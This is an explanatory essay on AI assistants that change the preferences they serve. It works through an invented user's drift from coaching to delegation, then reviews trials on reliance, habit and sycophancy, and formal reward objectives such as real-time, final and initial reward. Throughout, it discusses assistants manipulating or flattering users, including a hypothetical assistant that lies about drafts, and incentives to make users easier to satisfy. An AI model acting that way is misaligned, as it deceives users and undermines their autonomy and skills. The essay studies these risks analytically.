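# AI assistants that change the preferences they serve, and dependence that users endorse

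## Can an assistant serve wants that it has itself changed?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks on request. People usually judge one by how well it gives them what they want, which assumes that their wants exist before the assistant starts work and stay the same while it works. But using an assistant for some months may change what a person wants from it, and in particular may make them want to rely on it more. Economists and philosophers studied changing preferences long before such programs existed. AI researchers have since taken up the problem because an assistant can cause the change as well as have to respond to it.

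Dana, an invented user, starts a job at a housing charity that expects a monthly written report, something she has never done before. In January she tells her assistant that she wants to learn, so it should comment on her drafts and ask her what she is trying to say, but leave the writing to her. The assistant does this, but when she gets stuck it also offers a good finished paragraph. By spring she accepts most of these paragraphs. By September she has stopped drafting and just pastes in the month's figures and asks for the report. If a friend asks whether she would rather have the coaching or the finished text, she picks the text without hesitating.

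An assistant that follows Dana's January wish would answer her September request with an outline and questions about her figures, while one that follows her September wish would write the report. Each can claim to serve her. In January she was thinking about what sort of worker she wanted to become, and the later wish grew partly out of deadlines and the assistant's own offers. People ask friends to hold them to a plan for this reason. But Dana is an adult, and by September she has tried both arrangements and knows the job far better. Refusing her is paternalistic, even if the assistant cites her own earlier words. Asking Dana does not settle the question, because her answer depends on when she is asked.

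*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case. Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. In a variation, an assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction might discover that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. Alice ends up content, but in a state that would have horrified her at the start. Most readers will side with the earlier Alice, since her health is at stake. Dana's case gives readers less reason to favour her earlier preference, since plenty of sensible people stop writing their own reports, so it is a better test of whether the change itself is a problem.

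### What it means to align an assistant with preferences

Alignment means making AI systems act reliably in accordance with people's values. Values are hard to specify, so researchers mostly work with preferences, meaning what a person would choose or rate higher when comparing options. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes three principles for building AI systems, the first of which is that a machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. For an assistant with one user, this principle becomes preference matching, where the assistant is aligned to the extent that it satisfies that user's preferences.

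To let a computer optimise for a person's preferences, researchers use a reward function, which gives each of an AI system's actions a number for how much the person values it. January's Dana would give a coaching session a high number and a ready-made report a low one. The system chooses its action in each situation by a rule called a policy, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total of these numbers over all its dealings with her.

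Nobody can observe such a function directly, so Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would produce if applied to that person now. The numbers therefore reflect beliefs, moods and habits as well as preferences in the ordinary sense. A function learned from clicks, for example, will score clickbait as something people "prefer". Dana's September number for a finished report likewise reflects both her considered view of report-writing and her fatigue on the last day of the month.

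The usual practice is to learn one reward function and treat it as fixed. Dana has at least two, and they rank the same pair of actions in opposite orders. One could let the function depend on her current state of mind, but the natural way of doing so scores each moment by her preferences at that moment, so in September it uses her September preferences. As Carroll and colleagues point out, that is already one contested answer to the question of which preferences count.

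Developers do not usually learn a separate function for each user. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) arguably the most common method. Developers show people pairs of answers to the same request, record which answer they judge better, and use these choices to fit a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate any given answer. The standard statistical assumption is that raters sometimes pick the worse answer, but do so less often when the gap between the two is larger. Developers then adjust the assistant by trial and error until its answers score well with the reward model. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) stresses that raters typically judge answers against criteria such as helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, rather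 than by what they would want as end users. RLHF in this form therefore captures a general standard of good answers. Dana's own changing wishes matter when an assistant adapts to her, or when developers train on the approval of users like her.

Tomašev and colleagues give a reason for caution about having the assistant simply hold on to what Dana said in January. In their simulation, every user has an assistant that keeps a running record of the user's values and pulls the user back towards it. When circumstances shift, a strong and unvarying pull keeps people attached to values that no longer suit their situation, which the paper calls value lock-in. The pull is an assumption of the model, not a finding about real users, so the simulation shows what would follow if assistants worked this way. Dana could have faced the same problem. If she had discovered in March that she was far better at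 negotiating with landlords than at prose, an assistant still drilling her on paragraph structure in September would not be serving her.

In that version of the story, Dana has learned something, and the assistant could reasonably aim at her better-informed preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this approach for such cases, but they argue that it fails when a person's values themselves change through drift, deliberate choice or adaptation to their surroundings, and the new preference is no more informed or rational than the old one. If Dana knows nothing in September that would have changed her mind in January, and has simply become a person who would rather not write, the assistant can't use better information to choose between her two wishes.

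They propose that a general-purpose assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant rather than to satisfy preferences. Such an assistant respects a person's deeper values as well as the latest request, and leaves those values room to change in acceptable ways without manipulating them. This seems right as an account of what we would hope for from a human helper, but someone still has to decide whether Dana's drift towards delegation, which the assistant's ready paragraphs encouraged, was an acceptable change.

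### Reliance, dependence and enfeeblement

People blur the terms for Dana's situation in ordinary speech and, to a lesser degree, in research. Reliance is using an assistant for a task, and it may be easy to stop. One participant in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults understand dependence on AI, had ChatGPT put together an exercise routine because researching one took too long. If the service closed tomorrow, this person would have to spend an evening doing the research. Dana relied on her assistant in much the same way in February, when she took an occasional paragraph from it.

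Dependence is reliance that has become harmful or hard to give up. By September Dana could no longer write an acceptable report on her own in the time her job allows, and regaining that ability would take weeks of bad drafts. Participants in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* associated dependence with constant use and with handing tasks over, and described fading abilities, lost confidence and distress when the chatbot was unavailable. These perceptions, some of them about other people, describe how dependence feels and how it looks to others, but they don't measure how much skill anyone lost.

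Other researchers define these terms differently. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), which looks at software engineers, uses "dependence" to mean making a tool part of routine work because it is useful or necessary, which is closer to plain reliance. It reserves "overreliance" for cases where users trust a system more than its abilities warrant and skip their own checks. Similarly, *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) finds that research on AI-assisted decisions counts users as overreliant when they accept output that is wrong or harmful. By that test Dana is not overreliant, because her assistant's reports are fine. If anything about her case is troubling, it would still be troubling with a perfectly accurate assistant.

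Dependence is endorsed when the person, if asked, approves of it. Suppose Dana tells her friend that she knows she could no longer manage alone and would make the same trade again, since it gives her more hours with tenants. This goes beyond choosing the finished report each month, which she could do while wishing that she didn't, as many smokers do with cigarettes. Her approval expresses a meta-preference, a preference about her own preferences or how they may change. But it formed during the same months of use as the dependence, so we can't simply assume that it is independent evidence.

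Enfeeblement is the loss of people's ability to act, judge and govern themselves without AI systems. Dana cannot write a report but can still recognise a bad one, so she is dependent but not enfeebled. Suppose her manager reads only the assistant's summaries of the reports, and the trustees approve budgets that the same assistant drafted and explained to them. After some years nobody at the charity can tell whether the figures support the conclusions, or run the place if the assistant fails, even though each of them may have endorsed their own reliance on it.

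### Three questions about Dana's September wish

Whether the assistant changed Dana's wish depends on what she would have wanted in September without it, which nobody can observe. She might have tired of reports anyway. It is plausible that assistants can change what people want. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that a month of routine conversation with an AI shifted whom participants wanted to turn to for support, but this finding about a group does not establish what happened to Dana.

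If the assistant did change the wish, whether it did so wrongly depends partly on the means. Offering a paragraph to someone who is stuck looks innocent, but telling Dana that her drafts were worse than they were, so that she would hand the work over, does not. In *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), Franklin, Ashton and colleagues distinguish preference change from permissible preference change, and both from manipulation. Changing someone's preferences is not wrong in itself. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues against preventing all preference change, because people in many situations consent to it. Dana consented in January, when she asked for help in becoming someone who writes reports.

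Whether the result is bad for her depends on her skills, her time, her prospects and how exposed she is if the service fails or doubles its price. The answer can differ from the other two. An assistant that lied about her drafts might still leave her better off, if her hours with tenants are worth more than her writing. An assistant that behaved impeccably might leave her unable to pass the written test for a better job. And if her manager had halved the time for reports, so that she would have given up writing whatever the assistant did, the assistant did not cause her wish, but she still loses the skill.

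Preference-based evaluation makes these questions easy to confuse because it measures the result by the person's preferences. If using the assistant has changed those preferences, it has also changed the measure. In September, Dana sincerely rates the arrangement highly, but the rating would be high whether the change came about fairly or unfairly.

### Where the problem comes from

In 1953 the economist John Harsanyi asked how to judge a person's welfare when tastes vary. Derek Parfit made this a question about persons in a 1982 article and then in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). As Carroll and colleagues summarise him, nobody can judge a life from outside time, because every evaluation is made at a particular moment in it. In one of his examples, which *Parfit and the Russians* discusses, a young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit large estates. He is a socialist and means to give the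 land to the peasants, but he suspects that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise to withhold that consent if he changes his mind. When he is older and asks for her consent, she faces the same problem as Dana's assistant in September.

The Russian's wife, however, does not cause his ideals to fade and has nothing to gain from it. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) describes a helper that both causes the change and gains from it. The algorithms that choose what people see on social media typically aim at clicks. Russell argues that such an algorithm does better by this measure if it changes users so that their clicks become more predictable than if it just learns what they like and shows it to them. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*,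 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that quotes the passage, calls the claim bold and surprising and asks what evidence supports it. The question is fair, since Russell's argument is about what an objective rewards and doesn't show what deployed systems have done.

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) describes two links that may together give a content-selection algorithm an incentive to control its users' opinions. The content it selects influences those opinions, and the opinions influence the score it maximises. This incentive does not require malice or an identifiable plan.

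Both links can hold for an assistant. Its help affects what Dana wants, and if developers optimise it for her later approval, what she wants affects its score. Carroll and colleagues, following Russell, warn that a system optimised to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. Dana is much easier to satisfy if she wants finished reports than if she wants to learn, because a report takes seconds and usually pleases her, while coaching is slow and sometimes annoys her.

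Her September wish is still hers, and she may approve of having it. But the assistant helped to produce the wish, and perhaps the approval too, and may have been optimised in a way that favoured both. When she next asks for the report, how much authority should her present wish have over the one it replaced? Does her approval of her dependence settle the matter?

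## How using an assistant changes the wish to use it

Nobody can know what Dana would have wanted after a year without the assistant, but researchers can randomly assign people to different kinds of help, or to none, and compare what they do and want afterwards. Trials from 2025 and 2026 have done this for three ways that using an assistant might increase the wish to use it: working alone gets harder, a habit forms, and the assistant flatters the user. A fourth possibility is that the way the assistant asks shapes the answer, and the best evidence on this is mostly older research on how people choose. Most of the trials lasted under an hour and the longest lasted four weeks, while Dana's wish took eight months to reverse, so applying their results to her involves some guesswork.

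### Effort and skill

When Dana accepts the assistant's paragraphs, she misses the practice of writing them herself. Had she kept practising, a report might take her two hours by September. Without the practice it still takes five, and checking the assistant's version takes half an hour. Delegating now saves her four and a half hours a month instead of one and a half. That larger saving has changed her preference, although nobody has persuaded her of anything and she may care about writing as much as she did in January.

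Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested the early part of this process in three randomised trials with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, one group solved twelve fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and a control group solved the same problems without it. The researchers had given the model every problem and its solution, so a participant only had to type "answer?" to get one. They then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Pay did not depend on the score and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated a click on "skip" as a decision not to try. The other two trials followed the same plan, but one added a pretest and the other used reading comprehension instead of fractions.

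| Trial by Liu and colleagues | People analysed | Solved alone afterwards (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7%, not significant |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first trial probably overstates the effect. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with the sidebar could pass by copying, so weaker participants were more likely to stay in the AI group. When a pretest screened both groups in the same way, the gap in correct answers fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer distinguishable from chance. For fractions, the loss of performance therefore looks real but modest, and the loss of persistence is uncertain. The reading trial, which also had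 a pretest, found both losses, though with far fewer people.

How people used the model seems to have affected their results. In the pretest trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. This looks a lot like the difference between Dana's January arrangement and her September one. But participants chose how to use the sidebar, so the two groups may have differed from the start, even though their pretest scores were similar.

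Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder and asking for help again more appealing. They also suggest that people who rarely work without help never find out what they can do. The trials tested neither explanation. Each session took about 15 minutes, the final problems followed immediately, and nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next day. The researchers also didn't ask whether participants wanted the sidebar back.

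A longer study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), followed people over four weeks as they judged possible misinformation with and without an AI system. They were more accurate with its help. On new items that they judged alone later in the same session, their accuracy fell steadily from week to week, more steeply than their baseline accuracy. This suggests that the harm to unaided judgment can build up over a month, but this study also measured ability and not the wish for help.

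*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring the wish to use an assistant. In one of its experiments, the researchers assigned 592 people to do two small tasks with a chatbot, do two small tasks alone, or fill in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then got two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot. People who had just used it chose it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had just worked alone. People don't forget how to do easy tasks in a few minutes, so lost skill can't explain the gap.

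The chatbot did not save them time either. People who chose it took about seven seconds longer than people who worked alone. In a separate experiment, participants predicted that AI would save them 56 seconds a task on average, but it saved about 7. Using the chatbot made people more inclined to believe that it was faster, but did not significantly change their beliefs about effort. So relying on an assistant can come to seem like the better choice even when it isn't. Yu and colleagues point out that they measured choices straight after the first tasks, and that inertia might explain the result. They also found that people who did two tasks alone were no less likely to use AI afterwards than people who did the questionnaire, which is mildly discouraging for anyone hoping that a little unaided practice will protect against over-use.

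A study of how AI affects programmers' speed also found evidence that some are unwilling to work without it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, pays experienced open-source programmers to work on their own projects and randomly decides which tasks they may use AI for. Its first study, in early 2025, found that tasks took about a fifth longer with AI. In August 2025 it began a second, which eventually covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the second study's results had become unreliable because a growing share of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI. One developer compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks for fear of having to do them unaided, and one developer completed none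 of the tasks for which AI was not allowed.

These developers had a median of ten years' experience, and they turned down paid work on projects of their own choosing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some of them off. METR thinks the main reason is that developers now expect AI to speed them up much more, and that it probably does speed them up more than it did in early 2025. Its own estimates can't confirm that larger speedup. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI, but the uncertainty runs from 38% less to 9% more, and the estimate for new recruits was only 4% less. METR did not test whether its developers had lost any skill, and refusing to work without AI doesn't show that they had. The study does show that the wish to work with AI can become strong enough for people to give up money over it.

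Outside pressure can also make unaided work less worthwhile. A participant in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* who now uses a chatbot to write large parts of their code described a general pressure to move faster, which makes hours of unaided effort a poor use of time. If every charity in Dana's city starts producing reports in an afternoon, her manager may set deadlines to match. Her choice to delegate would then depend partly on other people's use of assistants, and a trial that assigns help to one individual at a time can't detect that influence.

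### Habit

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure a person gets from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or keep it going. The two usually go together, but someone may enjoy a social media feed less each month and still open it as often. Wanting to use an assistant, in this sense, can grow even if working alone has become no harder.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this split in two trials with 3,534 British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how much Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta, behaved like a friend. To do this they used a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activity as it writes, which pushes its answers towards or away from a trait. Adding the vector made the model warm, humorous and ready to claim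 feelings and experiences of its own, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers scaled the vector to produce five doses, from −1 (coldest) through 0 (the unaltered model) to +1 (warmest). In a preliminary study with 297 people, users noticed the differences and the text stayed coherent.

In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised the topic (personal and emotional matters or British policy debates) and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people had one session and answered follow-up questions about a month later. To measure liking, the researchers asked participants after each conversation to rate how likeable and how engaging the model was from 0 to 100. The main measure of wanting was how strongly participants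 agreed, when asked once a week, that they felt sad that the week's conversations were over.

Repeated use of the warm versions made them less engaging but increased the wish for AI companionship. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4, partly because people tired of the warm versions and partly because they grew fonder of the cold ones. Sadness at the end of the week rose in every group, by about 2 points a week, and faster with warmer versions. At the end of the month, people who had talked to a warm version were more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points out of 100. A single session had no such effect a month later. Attachment and the wish for future companionship both peaked at a moderate warmth dose of +0.5, and the warmest version put people off somewhat.

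Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their liking and wanting of the AI changed over time, because averages can hide the people who matter most here. Liking and wanting rose together for 45% of participants, and both fell for 18%. But 23% wanted the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 who get a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the warm version also discusses emotional matters with them.

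People did not find the warm versions more helpful, and a memory of past conversations made little difference to most outcomes. At the end, 44% of people chose to say goodbye to the model, with no significant difference between warm and cold versions. A month with a warm version produced no detectable change in emotional health (which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or in social health (loneliness and connection). People who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with the single-session group, though, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had not changed. That comparison wasn't randomised, but it hints that emotional conversations mainly failed to help, rather than directly causing harm.

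The trial provides limited evidence about lasting preferences. Its design is the strongest available, with random assignment, several doses and a full month of use, but its measure of wanting is weaker. That measure rests mainly on one statement about sadness, and the rise came largely in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access. People can feel sad about losing access without later returning. The researchers also paid participants to turn up every weekday, so the trial doesn't show how often they would have come by choice. It ended on the day the researchers measured participants' intentions, so it doesn't show whether they acted on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, describes the evidence on AI companions as early and mixed, and lists the lack of long-term evidence among the main difficulties.

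Dana's assistant writes housing reports and is hardly a companion, but the two kinds of product overlap. A third of the participants in the main trial had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, and most of these had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that the median 2025 model was about as warm as a dose of +0.28, not far below the dose with the largest effects. For Dana's reports, the relevant result is probably that people's judgements of the model's usefulness stayed steady all month and did not depend on its warmth. If Dana goes back each month because the reports are good, her liking and wanting still agree, and these trials give no reason to think otherwise.

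### Flattery

Making Llama friendlier also made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than was warranted. On standard tests, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trials used. Some of the effects Kirk and colleagues measured may therefore have come from the model's agreement with users as much as from its warmth.

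In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied how much the AI agreed with users. They first found that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. When readers of a Reddit forum had judged a post's writer to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. The 2025 preprint included two of these, with 1,604 people, and the version published in *Science* in March 2026 added the third.

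In the two vignette experiments, people imagined being the person whom outside readers had blamed in a dispute taken from the forum. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. One experiment also varied whether the reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, and the other varied whether the researchers said it came from a person or an AI system. In the live experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that the researchers had set up either to affirm them or not to.

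People who got approval felt more in the right, by between 1 and 2 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise, take the initiative in improving things or change their own behaviour, by 28% and 21% in the two vignette experiments and by 10% in the live one, where the quarrel was real. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those who had met disapproval apologised or admitted fault, against 50% of those who had met approval. Even so, people rated the approving replies as better and trusted their source more. In the first vignette experiment and the live one, trust was 6% to 9% higher, and people were about 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. This should worry any developer who trains models on users' ratings.

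A human-like style had no significant effect on people's judgement of the dispute or on their intention to return. In contrast, Kirk and colleagues found that warm versions did raise the wish for more. Warmth may need weeks to have this effect, since their own single-session trial also found no effect on future intentions. Or the warm versions may have worked partly through the agreement that came with the warmth. Neither team's design can distinguish between these explanations. Telling people that the reply came from an AI system lowered their trust in it but did not weaken the effect of approval on how they judged their own conduct.

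The experiments measured less than the word "dependence" in the title implies. Participants reported only their intention to rely on the assistant, by saying once, right after a single reply or chat, how likely they were to come back. Nobody tracked whether they did come back or found it hard to stay away. The experiments also compared approval with disapproval, without a neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies and found that readers often took them as approving. So part of the 13% may be people avoiding an adviser who had told them they were wrong, and the experiments can't separate this from the appeal of being told they were right.

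A sycophantic assistant would probably flatter Dana about her reliance on it. If she mentions in May that she feels a bit guilty about handing over the reports, it would tell her that this is a smart use of her time. The experiments suggest that she would then be more confident in her decision and more willing to use the assistant again. However, none of them tested approval of the user's own reliance, and the effect of a month of such approval is unknown.

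### Asking

Suppose the assistant could open each month by asking Dana either "Shall I draft this month's report?" or "Which part do you want to work on first?" She might honestly say yes to the first question and name a part in answer to the second. A developer looking at her record would then conclude that she prefers delegation or coaching, depending on which question the assistant had asked.

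Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of research suggesting that people often form a preference when asked for it instead of recalling one they already have. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard how many patients survive than when they heard how many die, although the odds were identical. Stated preferences also vary with whether people choose between options, rate them or price them, and survey answers shift with question wording and order. Kanwal and Tran present no data of their own, and the research they cite on this point mostly concerns surveys and laboratory choices, not AI assistants.

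Yu and colleagues found something similar with a chatbot. They asked one group of people whether they would rather do each of a set of small tasks alone or with AI, and people picked AI for 33% of them. A second group, of 498 people, did such tasks with a chatbot just below the answer box and used it for 47%. On the easy versions the figures were 20% and 38%. For a handful of tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, almost nobody said they would want AI, yet between 21% and 54% used it. Yu and colleagues interpret this as people underestimating how much they use AI. It also shows that the measured preference for AI depends on whether people are asked in the abstract or given a chat box. The chat box may have created some of the demand, or revealed demand that people didn't like to admit. Some participants used it only to check an answer or out of curiosity, and crowdworkers with little at stake may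 use whatever is nearest.

A default can work without asking the user anything. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) compared help that people requested with a button against help that arrived automatically after a period of inactivity, which each user set in advance. People with help made more precise moves in the task, but both groups made about as much overall progress as a control group without help. The paper suggests that early success with the AI strengthened trust and satisfaction, which then encouraged further reliance. This cycle is an interpretation of how people behaved during the task, and the experiment did not establish it. Dana's assistant was closer to the automatic version because it offered her a finished paragraph whenever she got stuck, but she had never chosen how long it should wait.

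Most of this evidence concerns what people say or do at a particular moment, and a different question a minute later might produce the opposite answer. The act of choosing may have a more lasting effect on preferences. Kanwal and Tran describe research in which people valued an option more after choosing it and valued the rejected one less. This happens most when the original preference was weak or uncertain, and some brain-imaging studies suggest that a difficult choice can have lasting effects on how people value the options. In January, Dana had never written a report and could only guess whether she would enjoy it, so her preference was uncertain. Each paragraph she accepted may have slightly strengthened her preference for accepting them. Nobody seems to have tested this with an assistant's offers over months, and doing so would be hard because the wording of each question about what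 Dana wants could affect her answer.

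## Eight answers to whose preferences count, tried on one case of reliance

Even if a developer could solve these measurement problems and knew exactly what Dana wanted in January, what she wanted in September and how the assistant had changed her preference, the developer would still have to decide which preference to reward in training. The usual method offers no guidance. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning was developed in settings with stable rewards, while human preferences drift.

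Carroll and colleagues built a model in which the developer must make this decision explicitly. In a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, a person's reward function depends on her cognitive state, meaning everything within her that affects how she judges the assistant, and the assistant's actions can change that state. The developer has to choose whether to evaluate each step by the reward function Dana had at the start, has now, will have at the end, or would have had without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that make this choice differently and find a flaw in each.

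### Dana in numbers

Dana's ratings below are invented. Each round stands for one monthly report. The assistant can coach her, write the report for her, or be absent.

| | Coaching | Having the work done | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| January ratings (she wants to learn) | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| September ratings (she wants it done) | 1 | 8 | 0 |

With her January ratings, Dana would rather struggle alone than have the report written for her. With her September ratings, she finds coaching irritating and wants a finished report. There are five rounds, and she starts with her January ratings. If the assistant writes the report, she has her September ratings in the next round, and if it coaches her or stays away, she has her January ratings.

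These rules are much cruder than anything in the trials on reliance, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. Dana took months to change her mind, and one month without the assistant probably wouldn't change it back. By her January ratings, the best plan is to coach her every time, and by her September ratings, it is to write every report for her. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

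In the formulas below, $R_\theta(a_t)$ is the number Dana gives to the assistant's action in round $t$ when her cognitive state is $\theta$. Her state is $\theta_0$ at the start and $\theta_H$ after the last of $H$ rounds. When outcomes are uncertain, the assistant maximises the expected total.

| Objective | What the assistant maximises | Closest practice | Best plan for Dana, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
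| Real-time | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(a_t)$ | Recommender systems trained for total engagement | Write every report (34) |
| Final | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(a_t)$ | RLHF, counting each piece of text as a step | Write every report (40) |
| Initial | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(a_t)$ | Learning a user's wants once, then training over long conversations | Coach every time (30) |
| Natural shifts | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \text{no assistant})\, R_\theta(a_t)$ | Research proposals only | Coach every time (30) |
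| Constrained real-time | The real-time sum, but only over policies that leave her state developing as it would without the assistant | None; proposed by Carroll and colleagues | Coach every time (30) |
| Myopic | $R_{\theta_t}(a_t)$, one round at a time | Most deployed recommender systems; RLHF, counting each reply as a step | Coach every time (6 a round) |
| Privileged | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(a_t)$ for a state $\theta^*$ that the developer picks | Methods that correct feedback for known biases | Coach (30) or write (40), depending on the pick |
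| ParetoUD | No single sum: every set of ratings must score the policy at least as high as absence, and no other such policy may beat it on one set without losing on another | None; proposed by Carroll and colleagues | Coach, with at most two written reports |

### Judging each round as it happens

Real-time reward scores each round by the ratings Dana has in that round, which is appealing because she is the one living through it. If the assistant coaches her throughout, she keeps her January ratings and the total is 5 × 6 = 30. If it writes every report, she rates the first one 2, but she then has her September ratings and rates the other four 8 each, for a total of 34. Real-time reward therefore favours writing the reports from the first month, even though Dana would rather have no assistant that month than one that writes her report.

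Writing scores low in the first month, but its later scores make up for this over enough rounds. Coaching leads 12 to 10 over two rounds, the plans tie at 18 over three, and from the fourth round on writing leads by a margin that grows by 2 each round. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar general result for simple cases with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the average score after the change is higher than any average available without it, real-time reward favours causing the change once the training horizon is long enough.

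Recommender systems come close to this objective when developers train them to maximise total engagement, because a click reflects the user's state at the time of clicking. A chatbot would also come close if its developers trained it on the sum of a user's thumbs-up ratings over a whole conversation, although as of 2024 Carroll and colleagues did not know of this being common practice.

The higher total for the finished reports, 34 against 30, means Dana is better off with them only if a point in January is worth the same as a point in September, and nothing in the way a developer collects ratings guarantees that. If her September ratings were 0.5, 4 and 0 instead of 1, 8 and 0, she would rank the three options in the same order, but writing every report would total 18 and coaching would win easily. People could also game the sum. If Dana knew in January how it worked, she could rate a written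 report at −100 to prevent the change. In September, when she prefers the reports, she could respond with a larger positive number, and nothing would stop the ratings from escalating.

Real-time reward can favour something that a person opposes in every state she could be in. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person in her original state rates being left alone 5 and being influenced 0. Influence moves her to a state in which she rates these 25 and 20. She would rather be left alone in both states, but both ratings are higher in the second, so the highest-scoring plan is to influence her in every round except the last. Over five rounds this scores 85, against 25 for leaving her alone. Carroll and colleagues would respect the preference she holds in both states, because if she valued the move to the happier state she could have said so in her ratings. One could argue instead that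 the move benefits her because she enjoys everything more. Respecting her preference seems right to me as a default for an assistant, but it relies on her ratings capturing what she thinks of the move.

The early investment pays off only because the training counts later rounds. Myopic reward leaves them out, so the assistant aims for the highest rating Dana would give the current round in her current state. It coaches her if she starts with her January ratings and writes the report if she starts with her September ratings, and either choice keeps her ratings as they were. The assistant never tries to change them, but it also won't put her through one irritating session for the sake of something she would value later.

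Short-sightedness does not rule out harmful influence either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that optimising for a person's current preferences risks shifting them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which earns a click now but makes the user trust the site less afterwards. A short-sighted system ignores this lost trust, which a longer horizon would count. It is also hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. In 2016 YouTube chose videos one at a time, but it based each choice on how long it expected the whole viewing session to last. Carroll and colleagues show that if such a system predicts well enough, and the company keeps retraining it on its own results, it converges on the same behaviour as a system that plans ahead.

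### Judging from the end or the beginning

Final reward scores every round by Dana's state after the last one, on the grounds that people often understand their choices better in hindsight. If the assistant writes every report, Dana in September gives an 8 even to the first one, which she disliked at the time. The total is 40, against 30 for coaching. Writing the report scores higher even over a single round, by 8 to 6, because the preferences she had beforehand don't count. Final reward therefore gives the assistant more reason to change her than real-time reward does.

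Carroll and colleagues think that RLHF, in which raters judge an answer after reading it, resembles final reward if each piece of text the model produces counts as a step, and myopic reward if each whole reply does. In Dana's case, over one round starting in January, myopic reward favours coaching and final reward favours writing the report. The only difference is whether her rating reflects her state when she asked for help or her state afterwards.

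These matches between objectives and practices are loose. They assume that the training data reveal each person's cognitive state, that everyone's state changes in the same way, and that the data cover all the states that matter. If these assumptions fail, which seems likely, the reward model blends the ratings of many people in many states. Carroll and colleagues say the result is closest to privileged reward, with privileged ratings that may not belong to anyone.

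Initial reward scores everything by the preferences Dana starts with. This is appealing because if training ignores changes in her ratings, the assistant should have no reason to cause them. By her January ratings, coaching scores 30, absence 20 and written reports 10, so the assistant coaches her. But if the developer records her preferences in September instead, the best plan is to write every report, for a score of 40. If she later decided she wanted to learn, the assistant would still write her reports, which would move her back to wanting them written. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking her again every few months might not help, because the assistant would have kept her in a state where she gives the same answer.

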